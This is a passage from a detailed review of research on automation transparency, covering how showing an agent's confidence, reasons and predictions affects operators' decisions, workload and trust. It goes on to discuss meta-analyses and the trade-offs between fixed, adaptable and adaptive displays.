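An agent's low confidence is more useful when it means the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. The agent in that experiment was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some rejected everything the agent recommended with low confidence,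 which was a good strategy overall but meant they also rejected the few recommendations that were right.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from stating the agent's confidence. Their 56 students steered a ship to avoid collisions, and half of them saw the agent's confidence as a percentage. Those who saw it followed wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages may have been too similar to be useful, since they ranged only from 65 to 80, although the agent was never wrong about the easiest turns and was wrong about four in ten of the hardest.

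An explanation given before the task looked more promising. In an earlier experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the agent took the rules of navigation into account. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in a previous study whose agent ignored the rules. They also followed more of the agent's correct advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule. But the agent's method had changed along with the instructions, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

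### Other results from the same kind of task

Greater transparency can also make people worse at judging an agent's advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which it made participants more inclined to agree with the agent. Participants rejected wrong advice less often and were less able to distinguish it from correct advice (lower sensitivity).

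The effect may depend on how reliable people expect the agent to be. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 participants on 120 missions each, with an agent that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. The instructions described it as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", without giving a figure. One display showed the agent's final scores for each vehicle, and the other also showed how it had calculated them.

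The fuller display prevented disuse. With only the final scores, participants had fewer hits when the agent was less reliable. When they could also see the calculations, the agent's reliability did not significantly affect their hits. The test was demanding because a hit counted only if the participant also recognised whether the agent's information was accurate.

The fuller display did not prevent misuse. Participants who used it rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable agent's wrong plans but only 65 per cent of the more reliable agent's. Participants who saw only final scores rejected 67 per cent of the more reliable agent's wrong plans, so seeing the calculations did not help. These figures are uncertain because the more reliable agent gave wrong advice in at most 12 missions, and the interaction between display and reliability was not significant.

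Because the agent's reliability varied, the experiment also tested whether trust was calibrated, which most earlier experiments did not. Participants' trust reflected the agent's reliability, averaging 3.1 out of 5 for the more reliable agent and 2.3 for the less reliable one. The gap was similar with both displays, so greater transparency did not improve calibration. Participants probably learned how reliable the agent was from the feedback after each mission.

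*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) found a similar tendency in two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants. People decided whether to close a school based on a snow forecast that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Showing the data behind the forecast tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable. People also tended to rely on the more reliable forecast less than they should have. Like the bias scores of the Australian students, this suggests that people sometimes agree with advice too little.

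Two newer Australian experiments found a weaker benefit from fuller displays. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested 73 students and then another 88 with an agent that was right 80 per cent of the time. In both experiments, the fuller display raised hits but not correct rejections, and sensitivity did not differ significantly in the overall tests. In the first experiment, hits rose from 88 to 92 per cent and bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48.

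The researchers pooled these results with four earlier experiments from their group. Across all six, the fuller display improved hits, sensitivity, speed, workload, trust and usability. It did not improve correct rejections, and it increased the bias towards agreement. The lack of improvement in correct rejections is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one experiment.

The improvement in sensitivity is less certain. All four earlier experiments in the pool had found an improvement, so the pool cannot include Bhaskara and colleagues' contrary result. The six experiments also used the same or very similar tasks, so they can't show whether the benefit extends to other tasks.

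### When people expect checking to pay

Why would people accept a bad plan when the screen shows what is wrong with it? The students in the 2024 experiment had not run out of time, since their correct decisions took about 11 of the 25 seconds available. The Australian researchers' main explanation comes from theories of how people monitor machines, including work by Moray and Inagaki. According to these theories, people inspect information when they expect the inspection to be worth the effort. Roughly, checking a plan is worthwhile if:

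chance that the plan is wrong × chance that a check would reveal it × harm avoided > cost of checking

An agent that errs in 35 plans out of 100 makes three and a half times as many mistakes as one that errs in 10. People who check the more reliable agent less often may therefore be using their time sensibly, although they will miss more of its mistakes.

If this is right, people should check more when a mistake would cost more. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) tested this by letting participants verify the agent's advice with a calculator, for a financial penalty. When the financial risk of a decision was higher, participants used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice, but they also reported a higher workload.

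In the same experiment, people with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more or less accurate. They may have avoided unnecessary work. But anyone who relies on an agent's account instead of an independent calculation loses a way to discover that the account is wrong.

Raising the stakes has not always helped people catch wrong advice. In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, students lost more of their bonus for a wrong choice on a high-risk mission, but they caught no more bad plans on those missions than on low-risk ones. When they could choose their display, they asked for the fuller one about as often at either level of risk.

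Low confidence should also make checking seem more worthwhile. In the 2024 experiment, students took almost two seconds longer when the agent was only somewhat confident. On those missions, they rejected 75 per cent of its bad plans with the fuller display and 74 per cent with the simpler one. If they used the extra time to inspect the agent's calculations, doing so did little to help them catch bad plans.

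In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) removed the agent's recommendation, which should give people more reason to study the rest of the screen. Without the recommendation, students correctly judged the accuracy of the agent's information 94 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent with it. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but tiny. Students chose the right vehicle less often without the recommendation (85 per cent against 89 per cent), so withholding advice would be a poor way to make people read more carefully.

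Telling people to check doesn't seem to work either. In the experiment in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), students whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy, though a more transparent display did. A defender of the expected-value account could reply that the message made checking neither easier nor more likely to reveal a mistake. But students may also have checked carefully and still missed the mistake.

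Most of these experiments can't distinguish people who didn't look at the information from people who looked but didn't understand it. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tracking participants' eyes or hiding the information until participants ask for it.

The design of the fuller display is one reason to think that some people looked and missed the mistake. When the agent is right, nearly everything on the screen supports its recommendation, so a quick look is enough to accept it with confidence. When it is wrong, the green outlines may still support its plan, and the only sign of the mistake may be a missing symbol, which students have to find by comparing the graphs with the map. This would explain why the display speeds up the acceptance of good plans more than it helps people reject bad ones.

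### Why people caught more mistakes in IMPACT

In Mercado and colleagues' IMPACT experiment, by contrast, people rejected more of the wrong plans when the display showed more information. The results most likely differ because the agent's mistakes had a different source. The IMPACT agent gave accurate reasons but lacked information that the participant had.

The Australian agent had the same information as the students but made mistakes in using it, so its stated reasons were faulty whenever its advice was wrong. A student who believed those reasons would have had good grounds for accepting a bad plan.

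Several other differences may have contributed:

- *Uncertainty.* The fullest IMPACT display named the factor that the agent was unsure about. The Australian agent at most stated its overall confidence, which told students to be careful but not where to look.
- *Room for improvement.* With the simplest IMPACT display, people accepted nearly half of the wrong plans. The students in the 2024 experiment already caught 72 per cent with the simpler display, perhaps because the map gave them everything they needed to work out the answer themselves.
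- *Frequency of mistakes.* The IMPACT agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave people more reason to check. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because Gegoff and colleagues' less reliable agent gave inaccurate information almost as often, and they found no overall gain in correct rejections from the fuller display.
- *Repetition.* IMPACT participants completed eight missions with each display, while the students in the 2024 experiment completed 100. Over so many similar missions, students may have settled into shortcuts that worked for most plans. However, they also received feedback after every mission, which should have helped them learn to recognise the agent's errors.

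The Australian result rests on more evidence per person. Each student in the 2024 experiment saw 25 wrong recommendations with each display, compared with three for each IMPACT participant. But both results could be right if the source of the mistake explains the difference.

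## What professional operators and pooled studies show

Experiments with students can't show whether transparency helps professional operators as much. The few experiments with professionals have variously found benefits, drawbacks and no effect. Reviewers who pooled many experiments, most with students or other non-experts, disagree about whether transparency helps on average.

### Nuclear control rooms

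*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. In two of them, the automation worked on individual components and included controllers, which might hold a water level steady, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Without a display of what these devices are doing, a crew that sees a valve close may not know whether a colleague, a fault or the automation closed it.

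*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), gives a fuller account. Skraaning and Jamieson showed the automation's activity beside each component on the plant displays, added screens for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave crews verbal messages about what the automation was doing. Crews with this information responded faster to disturbances, detected more abnormal readings, were more successful at tasks such as completing a start-up sequence, and found the work less complex.

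Messages that reported only which equipment had failed did not improve crews' awareness, but messages that also explained why it had failed did. Adding the explanation resembles adding level 2 of the SAT model to level 1, although it concerned a fault in the plant rather than an agent's choice. The crews rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Van de Merwe and colleagues caution that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. In another experiment they reviewed, a fuller display improved answers to SAGAT's factual questions but not SART ratings.

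Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment is closer to the situations the SAT model was designed for. An automated agent took over the plant's procedures and carried out a cold start-up, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Some crews had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. Others had two extra displays showing the agent's current step, any alerts, its upcoming actions and a history of its past actions.

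The extra displays did not affect awareness, workload or success in reaching the task's goals. Crews with the displays detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant's systems less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that displays of an automated system's inner workings can overload operators and distract them from their main task.

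Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents. Their results justify the caution but don't show that the agent was the problem. The third experiment also moved the information from the plant displays to separate screens and gave the crew less to do by hand. A fairer test of agents would show the agent's next step beside the valve it is about to open. The extra displays also showed mostly level 1 information, so we can't tell whether an agent's reasons or predictions would have helped the crew.

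### Navigators and pilots

The results were more favourable at sea. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 ship's navigators interpreted the output of a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings, in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

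The researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information the job requires, then developed the display in workshops with five, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this experiment.

Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness and increased workload and the time needed, but greater transparency cancelled out its effect on level 2 awareness (understanding).

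The reasoning was therefore useful in busy traffic, when a supervisor most needs to understand the system, but it took extra time to read. A few more seconds may not matter if the nearest ship is ten minutes away, but Van de Merwe and colleagues advise more care where time is critical. The experiment measured how well the navigators understood the system, not whether they would have overruled a bad manoeuvre.

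In an experiment described in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots worked on the ground to find alternative landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destination. They checked the diversions that an automated planner recommended, and did less to verify them when the display was more transparent. Less checking saves time if the display already contains what the pilots would have looked up, but it is a risk if the display is wrong. The same applies to Loft and colleagues' participants, who used their calculator less when the agent showed more information.

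In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) found clear drawbacks in a study of 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four jobs at once: pressing buttons when lights came on, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balancing the fuel in two tanks. The automation could take over one of the jobs when a computer model estimated that the aviator was overloaded.

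The researchers compared a transparent display, which showed the automation's state and rationale, with an opaque one. They also compared voluntary handovers, which the aviator had to approve, with forced ones. Every aviator experienced all four combinations.

In Vogl and colleagues' study, the transparent display increased the aviators' workload (η² = .35) and made them worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next (η² = .29). Both effects were large and the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They had also expected the display to improve trust, but it had no reliable effect (p = .098). Trust depended mainly on whether the handover was voluntary.

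The extra workload matters because the automation was there to reduce it. In the meta-analysis *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) found that automation that adjusts how work is divided between people and machines reliably reduces operators' workload. The transparent display may have offset some of that benefit by giving busy aviators more to read.

However, the study provides little evidence about the separate SAT levels, because the transparent display combined the automation's state with its rationale. It also didn't test how well aviators distinguish good advice from bad. The simulation was simple, so thousands of hours in real cockpits may not have made the aviators experts at it.

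These experiments suggest that the operator's other monitoring demands matter at least as much as professional experience. The navigators, whose task was to read the display, benefited from the extra information. So did the nuclear crews in the component experiments, who saw much of it on displays they already used. The start-up crews and the aviators had to divide their attention between the new information and other demanding work, and both did worse on some measures. But this comparison is across different jobs, and nobody has tested it directly by giving the same operators the same information with and without having to divide their attention.

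### What the reviewers concluded

Bhaskara's 2017 review covered five studies, all from the IMPACT, RoboLeader and Autonomous Squad Member series. She concluded that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that too much information could make it worse. Response time and workload mostly stayed the same, and the results for trust and usability were inconsistent. These are only possible patterns, because five studies, all connected with the SAT model's developers, are not enough to show how general they are.

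Skraaning and colleagues surveyed the research on the SAT model again in 2020. They found that performance and trust sometimes improved, but not reliably, and that the effects on awareness were only weak. They considered it premature to treat the model as validated.

Van de Merwe and colleagues cast a wider net. They searched three databases for experiments in safety-critical fields, whatever model of transparency the researchers had used. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met their criteria, and eight of those used the SAT model. They grouped the studies by what participants did:

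- *Responding to proposals* (six studies). Transparency tended to improve decisions, and none of the studies found a change in workload. Response times rose in some studies and fell in others.
- *Supervising and intervening* (five studies). Awareness and performance mostly improved or stayed the same, and workload mostly fell or stayed the same. The nuclear start-up was the main exception.
- *Monitoring only* (six studies). The results showed no clear pattern, partly because few of these studies measured performance.

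Only two studies in the review found that workload increased. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on the Autonomous Squad Member's display. In the other, participants supervised a simple robot on a track, and the increase was mainly in ratings of physical demand. The researchers suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each outcome rose, fell or stayed the same, but not by how much, because many papers reported too few statistics. Researchers have attempted to estimate the size of the effects in two meta-analyses. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published the larger one in 2023, and Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in it. Researchers cite it, along with the narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing decisions or adding to workload. Rajabiyazdi describes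 its statistical conclusions as partial and notes that Sargent and colleagues did not specify how they matched studies for comparison.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. To compare similar experiments, it grouped them by how many kinds of information the fuller display added. One of the resulting analyses combined ten studies and did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

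### What "cannot conclude" means

That result is easy to mistake for evidence that transparency has no effect. Rajabiyazdi expressed each study's result as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The analysis then averaged these results with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. Each study's weight is

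1 / (*v* + τ²)

where *v* is the uncertainty in that study's result and τ² is how much the true effects vary between studies.

Suppose ten studies have an average d of 0.3, *v* is 0.09 for each, and τ² is 0.16. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect would run from about −0.01 to 0.61. We could not rule out an average of zero, but a moderate benefit would be just as compatible with the data.

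A designer planning a new system needs the prediction interval instead, which estimates where the true effect in another, similar system is likely to lie. In this example, it runs from about −0.7 to 1.3, which is from substantial harm to a very large benefit. When true effects vary this much, a designer can infer little about any particular display from the average, even if it is clearly above zero.

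### Why the pooled answers differ

The reviews included different studies. Bhaskara's warning about too much information relied on the RoboLeader experiments, in which showing operators the age of a report led to more wrong acceptances. The 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues describe do not include those experiments, which helps explain why they found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate. Their review also excluded technical reports and studies that measured only trust or usability. Rajabiyazdi included studies of trust but required random assignment and a task involving uncertainty and vulnerability.

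They also combined different outcomes. "Task performance" can include the speed of a response, the number of targets spotted and the accuracy of a decision, and a display may improve one and worsen another. Decision accuracy itself combines hits with correct rejections, so it can rise even when people catch no more mistakes, as the Australian experiments showed. Van de Merwe and colleagues say that both hits and correct rejections improved in three studies, but they describe the results of two of those studies only in terms of overall accuracy.

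Study design affects which results look convincing. Suppose a fuller display raises scores by four points, and the standard deviation between people is ten, so d is 0.4. If 40 people are split evenly between the two displays, the F value would be about 1.6, which could easily arise by chance. If all 40 people use both displays, and their scores on the two correlate at r = .8, the F value would be about 16. The display has the same effect either way, but a reviewer counting significant results would record one benefit and one null result.

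A meta-analysis can correct for this by accounting for the design when converting F into d, as Rajabiyazdi's did. Without that correction, the effect in the second experiment would look about three times as large. Designs in which people use both displays have a weakness of their own, because what they learn from the fuller display may help them when they use the simpler one.

Finally, "low transparency" means different things in different studies. It meant a plan without reasons in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but a plan with reasons in Stowers and colleagues'. Rajabiyazdi's analysis of displays that add one kind of information addresses part of this problem, but the control display may still show anything from almost nothing to several other kinds of information. Adding a reason to RoboLeader's bare notification and adding a report's age to a message that already gives the reason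 would both fit this comparison. These two additions had opposite effects, so averaging them would hide both effects.

Meta-analyses are the best way to estimate an average effect and how much it varies, provided the studies are comparable and published results are not unusually favourable. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk of publication bias when presenting these results in 2023. Narrative reviews are better for identifying that results depend on the task or on where information appears on the screen, but not for measuring how large those differences are.

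Neither kind of review can establish whether professionals benefit from transparency. Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people without relevant expertise. Of the four that used experts, two counted ordinary car drivers as experts. Only one of the ten studies in Rajabiyazdi's analysis required a high level of skill. For a particular workplace, even a small experiment with the people who do the job is more informative than either kind of review.

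### The evidence by outcome

The table covers the individual experiments and the reviews. Strength refers to how consistently studies support the stated direction of an effect, not to the effect's size.

| Outcome | Direction with a more transparent display | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | Usually rise when people choose between an agent's plans. RoboLeader's reasons made little difference. | Moderate for students, and largely untested with professionals |
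| Correct rejections | Rose in Mercado and colleagues' experiment and with RoboLeader's short reason, but not across six Australian experiments. | Weak, and may depend on why the agent is wrong |
| Decision time | Fell in the Australian experiments, and nuclear crews responded faster to disturbances. Rose for navigators and in Stowers and colleagues' experiment. | Mixed, with no general direction |
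| Workload | Usually unchanged or slightly lower. Rose sharply for aviators doing four jobs at once. | Moderate for no increase in simple tasks, weak for busy operators |
| Awareness | Rose for navigators and in some student and nuclear experiments. Unchanged in the nuclear start-up, and fell for aviators. | Weak to moderate, with few studies and differing measures |
| Trust | Rose in several student experiments, was lowest with RoboLeader's short reason, and did not change reliably for aviators. | Weak for any general rise, and very little evidence on calibration |

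## Adjusting the amount of information to workload and task

An operator who reads an agent's reasons when little is happening may have no time for them when three boats approach the base at once. Designers could therefore vary how much a display shows with the situation. They would then have to decide whether the operator or the system chooses when to show more.

### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive displays

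A **fixed** display always shows the same kinds of information, which the designer chooses in advance. At the coastal base, every plan might come with its reasons and predictions, whether the operator has one plan to judge or six. Operators soon learn where to look on such a display. It fails when the designer's choice doesn't suit the situation, leaving operators with more to read than they can manage or without detail they had time to use.

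With an **adaptable** display, the operator decides how much information to show. The screen might start with the plan alone, and a click would add the reasons and predictions. Operators may ask for these because a route looks odd, the mission is unfamiliar, or they have a spare minute. The display returns to the plan alone when they click again or move on to the next mission. This arrangement fails when a bad plan looks ordinary, since the operator then has no reason to ask for more. Deciding whether to ask also adds slightly to the operator's workload.

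An **adaptive** display changes without a request from the operator. Vogl and colleagues' aviation study describes how adaptive systems work in general: they repeatedly monitor the operator, estimate the operator's state, and act when the estimate crosses a threshold. The system might monitor heart rate, pupil size, brain activity, eye movements or the phase of a flight. An adaptive display could also respond to the agent's low confidence or to how serious a mistake would be.

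High workload is a reason to remove detail, perhaps leaving only the plan and its predicted outcome, while low confidence and high stakes are reasons to add it. These conditions can easily occur together, as when a busy operator receives a doubtful plan for defending the fuel pier, so the designer has to decide in advance which takes priority. The system's estimate of the operator's state may also be wrong. Vogl and colleagues note that physiological signals are noisy and differ from person to person, and that models trained on some operators often work poorly on others. Even a correct estimate can lead to a badly timed change, such as removing a line while the operator is reading it.

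Adaptive transparency means changing how much the machine explains, and the evidence on it is mostly indirect. Most research on adaptive systems, such as *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), is about adaptive automation, which changes how much of the work the machine does.

### Time pressure and second tasks

Adjusting the display to workload makes sense only if workload affects how well people use it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an agent's choice of uncrewed vehicle. In a similar experiment with a 25-second limit, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would leave too little time for many of the slower ones.

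People with less time used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy, trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

This does not justify hiding detail from hurried operators. Suppose that time pressure lowers accuracy from 85 to 78 per cent with a simple display and from 89 to 82 per cent with a fuller one. Accuracy falls by seven points either way, but hurried operators are still four points more accurate with the fuller display. Hiding the detail would be justified only if hurried operators did better without it in an experiment.

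In 2023, Tatasciore's group tested the effect of a second task that participants had to do without the agent's help. They reported that greater transparency did not make up for the accuracy participants lost by doing two tasks at once. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that this experiment and the one on time pressure fit the group's usual pattern, in which most of the benefit comes from participants accepting good plans.

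People also differ in how much attention they can give a display. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants chose between vehicles with no, medium or high transparency. More transparency improved accuracy for people with better control of their attention, but not for those with poorer control. A designer might therefore adjust the display to the person as well as the moment. But a simpler display would only give people with poorer control less to read, because the fuller one neither helped nor harmed them.

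### When operators choose

In experiments on adaptable transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would make better use of a fuller display if they had asked for it. They reasoned that someone who requests information expects it to be worth reading, and may therefore read it more carefully.

In the first experiment, students looked at the map for six seconds before the agent's advice appeared. They rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 and then chose the simpler or the fuller display. In the second experiment, they started each mission with the simpler display and could switch to the fuller one at any time. In both experiments, students completed 50 missions with a choice of display, 50 with the simpler display and 50 with the fuller one.

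| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Hits, compared with the fixed simpler display | Higher | Higher |
| Correct rejections | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
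| Workload, compared with fixed displays | Higher | No reliable difference |

Students chose the fuller display on fewer than half of the missions, although it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. The researchers had designed it this way because people in a pilot study were reluctant to request more detail. On a real control station, where extra detail may take time to load or cover part of the map, operators might request it even less often.

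Perceived difficulty had a large effect on which display students chose. Missions on which they chose the fuller display had an average difficulty rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others (d = 1.03). In the second experiment, 63 per cent of the students who used the fuller display at all said they had chosen it for missions that seemed hard. Risk made little difference. Students chose the fuller display on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

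Having the choice did not make students better at judging advice than either fixed display did. It did produce more hits than the simpler display. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 91 per cent with the choice, 88 per cent with the simpler display and 92 per cent with the fuller one. Students therefore got most of the benefit for good plans while reading the extra detail on only two missions in five. But they also became more inclined to agree with the agent, and they caught no more of its mistakes.

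Students may have read the detail more carefully when they had asked for it. The researchers could not test this by comparing missions with and without a request, because students asked for it on the missions they found harder. The researchers suggest that students may also have misjudged which missions were difficult, or how well they could manage alone.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment whose results look more favourable. People who could request information as needed did so on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster and trusted the agent more than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and they were about as accurate. Stepping through everything is slow, though, so the faster decisions don't show that requesting information would be faster than using an ordinary fixed screen.

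Research on choosing how much to automate also suggests caution, because operators may not prefer what helps them most. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), operators performed better with an assigned level of automation than when they could choose. In a 2019 thesis by Lehman, participants tended to keep control themselves, even when the automation was highly reliable, and ran out of time as a result.

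### When the system decides

Vogl and colleagues' experiment with Army aviators shows how a workload trigger can work. The researchers avoided noisy physiological signals by using a model called IMPRINT, which assigned a workload score to each of the 192 possible combinations of demands in the simulation. The system displayed the score for the past ten seconds and projected it five seconds ahead. The projection was possible because the scenario file already contained the upcoming events, which no system in a real cockpit would have.

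When the score rose above an upper threshold, the system picked the job whose removal would relieve the aviator most. In a forced handoff, it took over that job immediately. In a voluntary handoff, it turned a switch red to suggest that the aviator hand the job over. When the score fell below a lower threshold, the system either returned a job or turned a switch green to suggest that the aviator take one back.

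The opaque display had only the switches, and the transparent display added a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds. Aviators could also use the panel to change some of the system's settings, so it gave them more control as well as more information. Neither display changed during the ten-minute sessions, so the study tested fixed transparency combined with adaptive automation.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and impaired awareness, but their own averages don't fit this well:

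| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding (SAGAT) | 70% | 85% | 57% | 82% |
| Prediction (SAGAT) | 21% | 36% | 72% | 54% |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |

Understanding was indeed lower with the transparent display, but prediction scores were about twice as high, multitasking was more efficient, and aviators did not rate their workload differently. The contradiction may come from the statistics. The researchers combined ten measures into fewer components before testing for an overall effect, and the direction of such components is arbitrary. A large effect therefore shows that the displays differed, but not which one was better. This makes the study weak evidence that transparency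 overloads busy aviators.

The results for handoffs are more consistent. With both displays, aviators understood the situation better and did better on the radio task when they had to approve each handoff. They also spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated, about 13 per cent when they approved handoffs compared with 18 to 33 per cent when handoffs were forced. Vogl and colleagues take this as a sign of greater trust, although ratings on their trust questionnaire did not differ reliably. Part of the gain in understanding may come from memory, because one question was about which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and people can more easily recall a change they approved.

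Forced changes may also create work for operators. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study* reports that when a system decides when to take over, operators have to monitor it, understand its logic and anticipate what it will do. An adaptive display could impose the same burden, because an operator who finds a reason missing has to work out whether the agent had none or the system hid it.

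Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs and a display that is opaque by default, with explanations on demand or in quieter phases of flight. The advice on handoffs has reasonable support, but the advice on displays rests on the doubtful workload result, and the study did not test giving explanations only at those times.

A workload trigger may also need to account for whether workload is rising or falling. *Effects of human–automation authority allocation on multitasking* compared two ways of dividing authority between people and automation in an experiment with 69 participants. One worked better as workload rose and the other as it fell. If the same is true of displays, the best amount of detail at a given workload would depend on whether the operator's workload had just been higher or lower.

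### The operators who don't ask and the details they don't see

Both ways of adjusting a display can withhold information from the people who need it. An adaptable display relies on operators to notice that they need more. Operators who wrongly trust the agent don't see that need, so those most likely to accept a bad plan may be the least likely to ask for the detail that would expose it. The same concern applies to operators prone to complacency, though they were hard to identify by questionnaire in the RoboLeader studies.

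The evidence for this is suggestive. In two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, about one in five students never asked for the fuller display. The others decided when to ask by how hard a mission looked, but an agent can make a mistake on a mission that looks easy. However, the students who never asked may not have trusted the agent more than the others did, and may only have wanted to avoid extra reading.

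A study of 17 military aviators also suggests that trust may not be the main influence on how much operators use automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that neither general trust in automation nor trust in the particular system predicted how much the aviators used it. However, they were more likely to follow the system's prompts to automate a job when their workload was higher. If busy operators respond to advice on plans in the same way, they will be more likely to agree when they have the least opportunity to check it.

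An adaptive display that hides detail when the operator is busy could hide it when the agent is most likely to be wrong, because the conditions that raise workload may also make the agent less reliable. Suppose an agent proposes 80 plans in quiet periods and gets 8 wrong, then proposes 20 during attacks or storms and gets 5 wrong. If each mistake does one unit of harm in a quiet period and five in a busy one, the potential harm is 8 units in quiet periods and 25 in busy ones. A display that hides the agent's reasons only in busy periods would hide them for a fifth of the plans, but those plans would carry about three-quarters of the potential harm.

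Tatasciore and Loft's participants made better use of advice with the fuller display, even in an experiment where some had only 12 seconds, so designers should not assume that busy operators ignore the reasons behind advice. Having an adaptive display hide those reasons may do no harm in extreme cases, when operators are too busy to read them.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to always show the fuller display when a mistake would be serious, whatever the workload. Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment offers some indirect evidence on this. The fixed displays appeared in random order on both high-risk and low-risk missions, and the fuller one helped no more when the risk was high, so reserving it for high-risk missions would have gained little. But a student who loses part of a small bonus has much less at stake than an operator defending a base, and in Loft and colleagues' experiment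 people checked more when more money was at risk.

A display could also add detail when the agent is unsure. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display was no more useful when the agent's confidence was low, but students used the same display for 100 missions at a time. If the extra detail had appeared only when the agent was unsure, students might have taken it as a warning.

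Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing operators how difficult each mission is likely to be for them, based on their past performance, to help them decide when to ask for information. They have not yet tested this. It would help operators who misjudge difficulty, but it would not reveal an agent's mistake on an easy mission.

Operators could also approve changes to the display, as the aviators approved handoffs. When workload rises, the system might offer to hide the reasons and do so only if the operator agrees. Vogl and colleagues' results make this reasonable to try, but they concern who does a task rather than what the display shows, and a busy operator may not welcome another prompt.

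A compromise is to always show the agent's predictions (level 3) and show its reasons (level 2) only some of the time, much as Chen and colleagues suggest for hurried operators. The usual experiments, which add the levels cumulatively, have not tested this, and an operator who can't see the reasons could still miss a mistake like the one about the ferries in the harbour search.

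## Two-way transparency between operator and agent

An agent's display, however detailed, carries information only from the agent to the operator. In the harbour search, the operator learned from the display that the agent was avoiding the ferry channel, but the agent could not learn that the ferries had stopped unless the operator told it. Under bidirectional transparency, the agent and the human keep each other informed of their goals, reasons and expectations. Chen's group added this idea to the SAT model in 2018, and researchers have since tested a few parts of it.

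### What the first model left out

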